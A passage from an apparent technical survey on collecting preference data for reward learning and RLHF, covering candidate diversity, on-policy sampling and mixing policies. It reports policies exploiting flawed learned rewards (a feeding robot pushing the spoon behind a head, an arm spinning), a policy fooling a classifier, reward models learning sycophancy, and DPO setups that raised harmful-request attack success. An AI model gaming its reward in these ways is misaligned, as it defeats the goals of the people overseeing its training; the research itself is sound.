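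On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 synthetic labels, the exploration phase improved learning speed and final performance. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the more varied clips. But some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the labels, because exploration also gives the policy practice at moving.

Unfamiliar states aren't necessarily useful. For example, a humanoid can lie on the floor in many different positions. Liu and colleagues also adapted PEBBLE to a maze that the policy saw only as images, and the policy never reached the goal, even with 5,000 exploratory runs and 1,000 labels. This test wasn't entirely fair to PEBBLE, because its designers had tested it on compact state readings. The exploration phase matters less for fine-tuning, since the policy can already do something worth judging.

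Liu and colleagues' own method gets varied trajectories from a planner. The planner samples a batch of action sequences and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where each one leads. It scores the predictions with the current reward model, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, and samples the next batch around the best few. After several rounds the candidates are nearly identical and would be hard for people to compare, so the method also saves rejected candidates from the earlier rounds. It does this at one random moment in each episode, so the start states vary too.

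The planner generates these candidates anyway, so saving them takes no extra work. In a simple maze with 60 labels, this method reached 100% success after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. But training the dynamics model had already taken 1,000 exploratory runs, compared with 150 for PEBBLE. The method reduces total interaction only if several reward models can share one dynamics model, for instance when a robot has to learn many users' preferences.

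No experiment tests the early candidates separately, so it's unclear how much they contributed. The labels were synthetic and error-free, and the simulated labeller skipped pairs with small reward gaps. The dynamics model could also show human labellers behaviour the robot can't reproduce.

### Responses that share the same values

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, the labels can't show which people would prefer a religious reply, no matter how many people provide them.

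Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts. They picked most of the responses to differ on one of two dimensions that sociologists use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

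People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of the human preferences.

Repeated sampling helped little. Four responses from one model at temperature 1 included at least one traditional response for only 15% of prompts, and at least one survival response for 30%. Coverage didn't consistently improve as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1. If every prompt were equally difficult, 15% coverage would mean that each response had a 4% chance of being traditional. A team would then need 23 independent samples per prompt to get a traditional response 60% of the time.

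The models can write traditional responses but rarely do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of response makes others of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. They do this by instructing one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, so each can depend on those before it. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values.

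They then tested whether this improves training. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and used three sets of candidate responses:

- independent samples from one Llama model
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models
- negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model

An AI judge labelled the pairs according to one value at a time, and the team fine-tuned Llama models on the labels with several methods, including DPO. With either kind of independent sampling, the tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated samples, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time, so using one model with a better prompt was more useful than using 21 models.

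Negatively correlated sampling even made it easier to teach secular values. Responses sampled the ordinary way already expressed them but rarely differed in this respect, so the labels provided little training signal about those values.

The same AI judge provided the labels and scored the results, so the experiment is better evidence about the candidate sets than about whether people would like the tuned models. The instruction is also specific to diversity in values, so a team that wanted to learn about tone or length would probably have to ask for variety in those.

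Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation opens with a choice among four responses, three that are negatively correlated and one ordinary Llama response. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

Many teams use a pool of models instead. ActiveUltraFeedback, a method for building preference datasets, uses 30. A pool requires running every model, and it adds variety in skill, length and formatting, but the PRISM result suggests that it may add little variety in values.

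A pool can also be useful before anyone labels it. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled responses from language models of many designs and sizes. They trained a reward model to score pairs of responses from the same model higher than pairs from different models, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. Without the first stage, the reward model was still competitive at predicting preferences, but an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it averaged 60.8 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 63.2 for the full method.

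### Accurate rewards and bad policies

Tien and colleagues found a much larger gap between how well a reward model predicts preferences and how well a policy trained on it performs. Besides Reacher, they used Feeding, in which a robot arm brings a spoon to a person's mouth, and Itch Scratching, in which it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task they generated 324 trajectories at the six noise levels and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels and ran a million steps of reinforcement learning against it.

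| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning had worked. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one.

In Feeding, the true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction. In the recorded data, the spoon was nearly always in front of the face, where moving backwards also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward backward movement, so the policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, successful runs happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it as fast as possible. The Itch Scratching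 reward put too much weight on two of the arm's joints, and the arm flailed in circles near the itch.

None of this could show up in the test pairs because they came from the same noisy experts. Each trajectory was an expert run degraded to some degree, so most pairs compared more and less competent versions of one approach. Any feature that correlated with competence could therefore help predict the labels. The torso-height example had the same problem with 100 labels, and this dataset had 52,326.

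Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but left Itch Scratching at about 1%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped a lot in Reacher but not in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Larger reward models gave no consistent improvement. Adding labelled trajectories from the latest policy, ten at a time for 50 rounds, didn't fix the problem either.

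They also penalised the policy for leaving the training data, which made performance worse. That penalty relied on a classifier that the policy seems to have learned to fool, so this result is weak evidence against the usual KL penalty, which needs no classifier.

HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With 7,140 pairs or more, its learned reward ranked policies in roughly the same order as the true reward. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model gets as an input. Noise may be enough for tasks that simple.

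Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created the same failure on purpose in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training pairs the larger cube was always red. The reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but 54% when they were swapped. When the model used camera images instead of state readings, swapping the colours reduced its accuracy from 83% to 17%, far below chance.

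Adding more of the same data improved standard reward models only slightly, even as the number of pairs per task rose from 200 to 2,000. Mixing in other tasks worked better, though not reliably. With images, adding one task in which the larger cube was blue left accuracy on the picking task at 17%. Training on four tasks, two with each colour, raised it to 53%. The reward model also receives a description of the task, so it could still learn a separate colour rule for each task.

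Hwang and colleagues solve this by asking labellers for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method finds the part of each trajectory's representation that aligns with the reason and makes that part account for the preference. With state readings and two tasks, accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap rose to 82%, and was still 78% when only a quarter of the labels had reasons. But these reasons were synthetic and always named the right feature, which real labellers won't always do. If the simulator can produce large blue cubes, adding some to the training pairs seems simpler.

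Similarly, reward models for text learn misleading features from preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists length and sycophancy (flattery or needless agreement with the user) among these features, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds style. Both papers propose changing how the reward model learns rather than changing the candidate pool.

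### Which method to use

The choice of method depends on what the dataset lacks. The last column of the table lists the contrasts each method makes possible, but a team can still waste them by pairing the trajectories badly.

| Method | Varies contexts? | Varies trajectories within a context? | Main contrasts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start states or prompts | Yes | No | Usually the same ones in new settings |
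| Higher temperature | No | Yes, mainly in wording | Small differences, or sense against nonsense |
| Action noise | No | Yes, mainly in quality | Skilled against clumsy |
| Checkpoints | No | Yes, mainly in skill | More trained against less trained |
| Diversity loss with a success filter | No | Yes, in approach | One way of succeeding against another |
| Early and final planner candidates | Yes, if the planning moment varies | Yes | Rough plans against refined ones |
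| Exploration before the first label | Somewhat | Yes | Many, but often irrelevant to the task |
| Negatively correlated sampling | No | Yes | Whatever the instruction asks to vary |
| Pool of models | No | Yes | Differences in skill and habits between models |

For a humanoid that can already run, a few noisy trajectories are enough to teach it that falling is bad. Most of the budget should go to trajectories from policies that run in different ways and start from a range of poses. A chatbot team can use negatively correlated sampling for the qualities it wants to learn about, and keep some ordinary responses in the pool because those are what the policy produces.

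In either case, it is worth listing the features that tend to accompany success and deliberately generating trajectories in which those features and success don't occur together. For the humanoid, that could mean a robot that stands perfectly upright but stays in place. For the feeding robot, it would have meant including some runs with the spoon behind the person's head. Adding noise to an expert rarely produces such runs.

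## Collecting new data from the policy being trained

Even a varied candidate pool contains only trajectories that its behaviour policies could produce. As the policy being trained changes, it may start doing things that no trajectory in the pool shows. A team can keep training on the fixed dataset, or generate new trajectories from the current policy and label those.

A fixed dataset is much more convenient than on-policy data. Labellers can do all their work in one go, other teams can reuse the pairs, and anyone can inspect them before training starts. Collecting on-policy data requires labellers to be available throughout training, so most experiments with it use synthetic preferences. Using a reward model to score new trajectories is a compromise that requires no new labels, but the team learns nothing new about what people prefer.

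### How a varied dataset goes stale

Suppose a humanoid dataset is 60% falls, 25% shuffles, 14% jogs and 1% sprints. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 200 compare a sprint with something else, which is plenty to teach the policy that sprinting is good, but only about one compares two sprints.

After some training, half of the policy's trajectories are sprints, compared with 1% in the data. The policy still has to learn to sprint well, but only one pair in the dataset compares two sprints. A reward model will still score different sprints differently, but it is extrapolating from falls, shuffles and jogs. If the team drew 10,000 new pairs from the current policy, about 2,500 would compare two sprints.

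New data can also become too narrow. If the policy later sprints 99% of the time with nearly the same stride, about 98% of its pairs compare two near-identical sprints and provide almost no useful information. And if the policy never hops, collecting more on-policy pairs can't show whether people would prefer hopping.

### Labelling what the policy does now

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that data can become outdated even when labelling continues throughout training. PEBBLE and similar methods store past trajectories in a buffer and pick pairs from it to label. Many of those trajectories come from older versions of the policy, so labelling them may make the reward model more accurate overall, but mostly for behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

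In a small navigation task with eight labels, both random selection and selection by reward-model disagreement often picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. On three walking and running tasks, the current policy also gave low probability to the actions in the segments PEBBLE selected. Limiting PEBBLE to recent trajectories, with no other change, raised these probabilities and considerably improved performance.

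The full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), usually picks its pairs at random from the last ten trajectories. When updating the policy's value estimates, it draws half of the experience from recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer. It also takes 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair and gives them the same label.

Hu and colleagues use an error bound to motivate collecting new data from the policy being trained. If the learned reward is off by ε on average in the states and actions the policy visits, and value estimation adds an error of α, the total error in the policy's estimated value is at most ε/(1 − γ) + α. With a discount γ of 0.99, that is 100ε + α. Reward errors elsewhere don't affect the bound. But the bound applies to evaluating the current policy, and finding a better one may depend on rewards for states and actions the current policy hasn't visited.

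The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which adds pairs labeled by the reward model. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
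| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door (success) | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and label budget. The gap in any one combination is less certain, because each average covers five runs, which varied a lot. On the four-legged walking task, the standard deviation was about 300 for both PEBBLE and QPA. The labels in these comparisons were synthetic, but QPA also beat PEBBLE on the cheetah running task with 100 labels the researchers gave by hand.

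### New trajectories, old labels

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied when new trajectories help a language model if the reward model that scores them never gets new labels. The first experiments used a toy problem in which each response had ten tokens and the reward was known exactly. With the total number of samples fixed, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches and continuing to train on them as the policy changed. The difference was large when the best responses were rare under the reference policy, and much smaller when they were common.

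The same happened when language models were rewarded for the length of their responses. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy rarely produced, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster with smaller, more frequent batches. When it favoured responses of average length, batch size hardly mattered. More frequent sampling also helped on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, where the reward imitated human preferences.

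*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of this advantage to coverage. In the earlier example of running, falling and standing still, probability could shift to standing still because no pair included it. If the reference policy runs half the time, falls half the time and never stands still, then at β = 0.1, errors of only 0.1 each in the rewards that DPO implies for running and falling can make the trained policy stand still 63% of the time.

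Song and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from the reference policy unless the reference policy covers every possible response. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this because it samples from the current policy. Once the humanoid starts standing still, the penalty applies to those samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, so the reference policy only has to cover policies within that limit.

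That requirement may still be hard to meet. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100, and a policy that far from the reference policy can produce some responses vastly more often than the reference policy does.

HyPO trains on the fixed pairs with DPO and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses. On a Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44% to 51% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO uses no new labels and no reward model, so some of the benefit of on-policy sampling comes from checking what the policy currently produces. PPO still had a higher win rate, but it requires a reward model and more memory.

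### How coverage can improve during training

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each round of labelling can make the next more informative.

Their definition of coverage uses V(π), the covariance of the features φ across a policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If both members of each pair are independent samples from π, the design covariance matrix Σ from earlier is 2V(π). The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number for which

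vᵀV(π*)v ≤ C × vᵀV(π)v for every direction v,

where π* is the target policy and π the policy that generates the data. A value of 50 means that, in some direction, the target's responses have 50 times the variance of the sampled ones. C(r) is the largest coefficient among policies whose weights are within a distance r of the target's. It is never more than e^(2r).

On-policy DPO samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, labels them, trains on that batch, and repeats. After a batch of n pairs, the squared distance to the target is at most a constant times C(r)/n, ignoring a logarithmic term. C(r) shrinks as the distance shrinks, so another batch of the same size gives a more accurate result.

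For example, suppose the policy starts at a distance of 3, C(r) has its worst possible value, and each batch gives a squared error of C(r)/100. The second row shows the result if every batch comes from the starting policy instead.

| Batches labelled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, sampling from the current policy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Distance, sampling from the starting policy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

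It would take about 265 batches from the starting policy to match the result of four batches from the current policies. The on-policy row also stops improving at about 0.11, because label noise limits how much can be learned from a batch of that size.

In the general result, R is the largest possible starting distance. If batches are larger than a threshold that grows with C(R), the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the noise limit. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms, getting within ε of the target takes

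- C(R)/ε² labels for an offline learner in the worst case
- the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) × log(R/ε) labels for on-policy DPO.

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because C(R) is multiplied by 1/ε² in one case and only by a logarithm in the other. At high accuracy both methods still need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², but with on-policy DPO the starting policy's poor coverage doesn't multiply that number.

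The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference policy. It comes from a case chosen to be hard, where the reference policy strongly favours a few options and the target is nearly uniform. Pairs from another source have their own coverage coefficient, so a well-designed fixed dataset could do better.

The convergence result assumes Bradley–Terry labels, a policy whose scores are linear in the features, and a target whose responses vary in every feature direction. The last assumption excludes a target that always sprints the same way.

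In the experiments, a reward model provided the labels. On the summarisation task, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass through the data and then got worse. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot that started with a 32.0% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the win rate to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%.

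But the offline runs reused the first round's pairs, while the on-policy runs got new pairs every round. By the end, the on-policy runs had trained on three times as many different labelled pairs as the offline runs in the chatbot experiment, and five times as many in the summarisation experiment. The comparison therefore confounds the source of the data with its amount. A better control would give the offline runs the same number of different pairs, all from the starting policy.

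*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes a more direct test of coverage. The experimenters saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it, and trained an offline algorithm on it. In the original order, the data would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled data worked barely better than training on an ordinary offline dataset, so coverage alone can't explain the online advantage.

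The 2026 theory doesn't explain this result. In that theory, the order of the pairs doesn't affect which policy minimises the DPO loss, and the shuffled dataset includes the informative late batches, so offline training on it should work nearly as well. One possible explanation is that a neural network learns more from a pair when its current behaviour resembles the two responses. The problem Song and colleagues found may also explain the result, since shuffled training includes no check on what the policy is producing. Under either explanation, a team that borrows the data from someone else's on-policy run can't count on the same benefit.

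### Sampling beyond the current policy

On-policy sampling works badly once the policy repeats itself, and some training methods encourage repetition. Kim and colleagues examined REBEL, which fits the policy to a reward model's score differences and updates the reference to the latest policy after every round. If the penalty weight β stays the same, each round applies the full reward again, so after K rounds the policy is proportional to the original reference times e^(K × reward/β).

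Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their reward gap is 1 and β is 1. After one round the better response has a probability of 73%, and two samples differ 39% of the time. After five rounds it has a probability of 99.3%, and two samples differ only 1.3% of the time. With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 73%.

REBEL's win rate on the chatbot task peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts the reward already reflected in the policy, reached 44.1%. These differences are small, and the algebra is a stronger reason than the win rates to keep the original reference.

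Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the policy generates pairs. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a version pushed further away from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With z again as the score for each possible next token, the two versions use

(1 + β) × z_current − β × z_reference and (1 − β) × z_current + β × z_reference.

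Suppose β = 0.1 and there are two possible tokens. If the current policy gives one of them a probability of 80% and the reference gives it 50%, the two versions give it about 82% and 78%. The change is tiny for one token but can add up over a long response.

Feng and colleagues proved that, with an idealised form of their sampling, a DPO update points in nearly the same direction as an update on the true KL-penalised objective. Sampling both responses from the current policy doesn't guarantee this.

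In a second round of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PILAF reached an average reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25, compared with −10.16 and 35 for ordinary sampling. It matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling, although each pair took 1.5 times as much computation to generate. When training started from an overfitted policy, PILAF also ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence than ordinary sampling. The reward model that scored these policies had also labelled their training data.

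PILAF explores only along the line between the reference and current policies. In the first round these are identical, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. If neither policy gives religious advice, the versions PILAF derives from them are unlikely to give it either.

*Posterior sampling for preference learning* (PSPL) instead explores wherever the labels leave the reward uncertain. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* for teams that already have a fixed, possibly biased dataset. The method uses that dataset to form a probability distribution over possible rewards and environment dynamics. In each round, it

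1. draws two guesses about the reward and dynamics from the distribution
2. computes the best policy for each guess
3. runs both policies once and asks which trajectory is better
4. updates the distribution with the answer.

If the old data only compare running with falling, one guess at the reward function may reward torso height and the other speed. The policies trained on these guesses could then produce a humanoid standing still and one dashing forward, a comparison missing from the old data. As the guesses converge, so do the policies, and exploration decreases.

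PSPL also models how reliable the original labeller was with two numbers, one for how consistently they choose and one for how well they know the true reward. In two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, more offline pairs and more reliable labellers led to better final policies. PSPL also beat two earlier methods, but only one of them was given offline data, so only that comparison is fair.

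Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of new comparisons and, if the labeller is good enough, exponentially with the number of offline pairs. The second result deserves caution because the bound has no explicit term for what the offline pairs cover. Ten thousand pairs that all compare running with falling would give an excellent bound. The exact method also requires solving for the best policy twice per round, so the team uses an approximation in practice. Their test on image generation gives only limited evidence that the method scales.

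Kim and colleagues propose a simpler mixture for DPO, with half of each batch coming from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to vary widely in every feature direction. In theory, two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage is. They didn't test this sampler on a language model, and building the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

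### When to refresh and how much to keep

Whether to use old data depends on what they are for, and the best evidence comes from QPA. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the pairs to be labelled from the whole buffer instead of from recent trajectories, performance fell on their locomotion tasks. But they kept all the old labels for training the reward model. They also found that the policy's value updates worked better with 50% recent experience than with none, and about as well with 80% as with 50%.

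A robotics team should spend new labels on recent trajectories and keep its old labels. Choosing from the ten most recent trajectories usually worked well, while choosing from only five sometimes brought little improvement, possibly because the pairs were too similar. With 50, QPA lost its advantage on the four-legged running task. The old trajectories in these tests were random leftovers from a worse policy, so the results don't count against reserving some labels for deliberately varied trajectories, such as a humanoid standing still.

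None of these experiments shows what share of old pairs works best for language models. Kim and colleagues train each round on the newest batch alone, while HyPO keeps every old pair. The half-and-half sampler has a theoretical justification, but its fixed half is a carefully designed set, not pairs left over from earlier rounds. Without better evidence, it is reasonable to keep the old pairs, take most new ones from the current policy, and check whether removing the old ones improves results on new prompts.

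Tajwar and colleagues found that collecting new data matters most when good behaviour is rare under the reference policy. They also found that training can sometimes reuse a batch for more than one update before collecting another. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, while a simpler method that imitates its own best responses did better with two updates than with one but got worse with many. If the number of labels is limited, the theory from Kim and colleagues supports collecting larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when label noise is the main source of error.

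A large fall in the probability the current policy gives to the labelled trajectories is a sign that the data are going stale. If most pairs in a new batch are then nearly identical, sampling more often won't help, and the team should instead vary how it generates trajectories.

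## Combining data from several policies

A team often has recordings from more than one behaviour policy, such as old checkpoints, a colleague's controller or a dozen language models. Combining them adds more behaviours to the candidate pool with little extra work, but it can also make the trained policy worse, for different reasons in robotics and in text.

The number of source policies doesn't determine how varied the contrasts in a preference dataset are, although papers on the subject tend to call data from one policy homogeneous. A single humanoid policy that sometimes sprints, jogs or hops can provide comparisons between all three. A dataset that always pairs a policy that runs well with one that falls over repeats the same contrast, even though it has two sources.

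### Mistaking a bad policy for bad luck

Suppose a humanoid can cross a gap on a narrow beam or take a longer detour. A skilled policy earns 20 points on the beam and 15 on the detour. A clumsy policy falls off the beam and earns nothing, but earns 10 on the detour. Labellers should therefore prefer the beam when the skilled policy is in control and the detour when the clumsy one is.

CPL can't represent this, because it scores every action as if the best possible policy would take over afterwards. If the beam is preferred in one comparison and rejected in the next, that assumption leaves only chance to explain the difference, such as the beam sometimes being slippery. With enough clumsy runs in the data, the trained policy will take the detour, even though a skilled robot should use the beam. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *likelihood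 mismatch*.

Their method, PPL, requires a record of which policy produced each segment. It scores an action as

score = Q^π(s, a) − V*(s).

V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would expect from state s. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a and then continuing with the behaviour policy π. The score is the negative of the regret, so zero is perfect. CPL's score has the best policy in place of π, which makes a difference for the clumsy robot. (The table ignores the bonus that both methods give for random actions.)

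| Route | Policy in control | Points earned | PPL score | CPL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Skilled | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | Skilled | 15 | −5 | −5 |
| Beam | Clumsy | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Detour | Clumsy | 10 | −10 | −5 |

PPL's scores favour the detour for the clumsy robot, as the labellers do, while CPL's favour the beam for both.

In practice nobody knows Q^π or V*. Cho and colleagues prove that the score also equals

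α × [ log π*(a|s) − D ],

where π* is the best policy. D is the KL divergence between the behaviour policy and π*, added up over the states that the behaviour policy goes on to visit, with later states discounted. The log-probability is CPL's score, and D is a penalty for how the run continues. In the example, that penalty is 20 points for the clumsy robot on the beam and 5 on the detour.

During training, the current policy replaces π*, and the loss compares the winner's total score with the loser's, as in CPL. The difference between the two D terms is the *contrastive KL term*. It pulls the policy towards the winner's behaviour policy in the states the winner visited, and away from the loser's in the states the loser visited.

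Computing D exactly would require new runs from every recorded step. PPL instead approximates it by averaging the log ratio of the behaviour policy's probability for each recorded action to the current policy's over the next few steps of the segment. With zero lookahead steps, PPL is the same as CPL. The behaviour policies' probabilities are fixed numbers in PPL's approximation, so the policy labels change a pair's weight but not the direction of its update to the policy.

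A team that runs its own policies can save these probabilities with almost no extra effort. For old recordings, PPL can treat each segment as if it came from a deterministic policy that was certain to take the recorded actions. This workaround lowered performance slightly on single-source data and much more on mixed-source data.

### What happened on the robot arm

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the six simulated robot-arm tasks that Hejna and colleagues had used, which come from a benchmark called MetaWorld. Their single-source data came from a policy that succeeded about half the time. The mixed-source data combined runs from that policy with runs from one that succeeded 20% of the time. An expert policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward, labelled pairs of 64-step segments. These are the success rates, in percent, when the labels covered every possible pair of segments:

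| Task | CPL, single-source | CPL, mixed-source | PPL, single-source | PPL, mixed-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 22.7 | 1.2 | 83.5 | 59.7 |
| Button Press | 64.3 | 49.7 | 79.8 | 73.8 |
| Door Open | 29.0 | 17.3 | 39.3 | 25.8 |
| Drawer Open | 54.0 | 26.0 | 69.2 | 58.5 |
| Plate Slide | 65.5 | 59.2 | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| Sweep Into | 69.8 | 51.2 | 72.8 | 57.3 |
| Average | 50.9 | 34.1 | 68.2 | 57.5 |

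CPL did worse with mixed-source data on every task. PPL declined less on average and improved slightly on Plate Slide. Its large drop on Bin Picking is uncertain because the four mixed-source runs on that task had a standard deviation of 18.6 points. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, PPL declined only from 87.2% to 83.8% on Bin Picking.

The mixed-source data also contain more bad behaviour, so the drops may not be due to mixing alone. If half the runs came from each policy, average success in the data fell from 50% to 35%. Supervised fine-tuning, which just imitates the winning segments, fell from 58% to 43% on average, nearly as much as CPL, although imitation assumes nothing about why a segment won. P-IQL, which learns a reward first and ignores policy labels, fell from 63% to 52%, about as much as PPL. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the low-skill runs.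 A fairer test would combine two policies that each succeed half the time but behave differently.

An expert's critic normally estimates what would happen if the expert took over after each action, as CPL assumes and PPL does not. If the critic that produced the labels did this, the labels contained no likelihood mismatch, and something else must explain PPL's advantage.

PPL also had no clear advantage on Hejna and colleagues' original single-source data, where it averaged 65% and CPL averaged 64% with every pair labelled. When Cho and colleagues generated their own data, they kept the steps after a robot had succeeded, which the original code removed, and their labels may have been noisier. On Bin Picking, CPL scored 76% with the original data and 23% with the new single-source data, so these changes to the data mattered more than adding a second policy.

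None of this rules out likelihood mismatch, and the drop with made-up policy labels is some evidence for it. But the experiment is better evidence that direct training is sensitive to data preparation than that mixing policies is itself harmful.

### New segments or more comparisons

The same experiment compared two ways of using labels. *Dense* labelling compares every segment with every other, while *sparse* labelling uses each segment in only one comparison. Average success across the six tasks, in percent, was:

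| Method | Single-source, dense | Single-source, sparse | Mixed-source, dense | Mixed-source, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58 | 55 | 43 | 44 |
| P-IQL | 63 | 69 | 52 | 58 |
| CPL | 51 | 51 | 34 | 40 |
| PPL | 68 | 72 | 57 | 66 |

Cho and colleagues attribute PPL's improvement to the wider range of states and actions in the sparse data, and describe the improvement as a difference between PPL and the other methods. By these averages, though, P-IQL also improved, as did CPL on mixed-source data.

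This seems to contradict the earlier finding that CPL did better with 2,500 densely compared segments than with 20,000 sparsely compared ones. Hejna and colleagues also fixed the number of segments at 5,000 and increased the comparisons per segment, which helped CPL on every task except Plate Slide. But that test only shows that extra comparisons help when their number isn't limited, not where to use a limited number of them.

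Dense labels are less informative than their number suggests. The reward gaps between segments A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and C, so the 2,500 segments have only 2,499 independent differences, however many pairs they form. In the sparse set, all 10,000 differences can be independent. With dense labelling, if the critic misjudges one segment, the error can also affect all 2,499 of its comparisons.

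A team that pays people for each label should spend most of its budget on segments that nobody has compared yet. If a reward function or critic provides the labels, scoring 2,500 segments is enough to label all of their roughly three million pairs, so it makes more sense to compare each segment with many others.

### When style gives away the source

Likelihood mismatch matters less for chatbots, because labellers usually see the whole response and don't have to guess how it would have continued. But each language model has a recognisable style. If the data mixes responses from several models and one model's responses usually win, the policy can learn to copy that model's style instead of whatever made its responses better.

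Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that combining data from several policies can be dangerous in safety training. They used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They kept the same 10,000 safety-related prompts but varied the source of the responses and labels. They then tried 100 harmful requests on each trained model and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

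| Responses in each pair | How the winner was chosen | Attack success, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model being trained | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| From a pool of 11 models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| From the original dataset | Human label | 26% | 4–41% |
| From a pool of six small models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o and the model being trained | GPT-4o always wins | 54% | 30–66% |
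| A larger open model and the model being trained | The larger model always wins | 55% | 33–69% |
| A human-chosen response and the model being trained | The human-chosen response always wins | 57% | 31–69% |

On the pairs with GPT-4o, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. A simple linear classifier could also separate the winners from the losers nearly perfectly. DPO can separate them by making GPT-4o's phrasing more likely and the policy's own phrasing less likely. Once this has opened a wide gap between the two responses, DPO gives the pair almost no weight, so the policy learns almost nothing more from it about refusing harmful requests.

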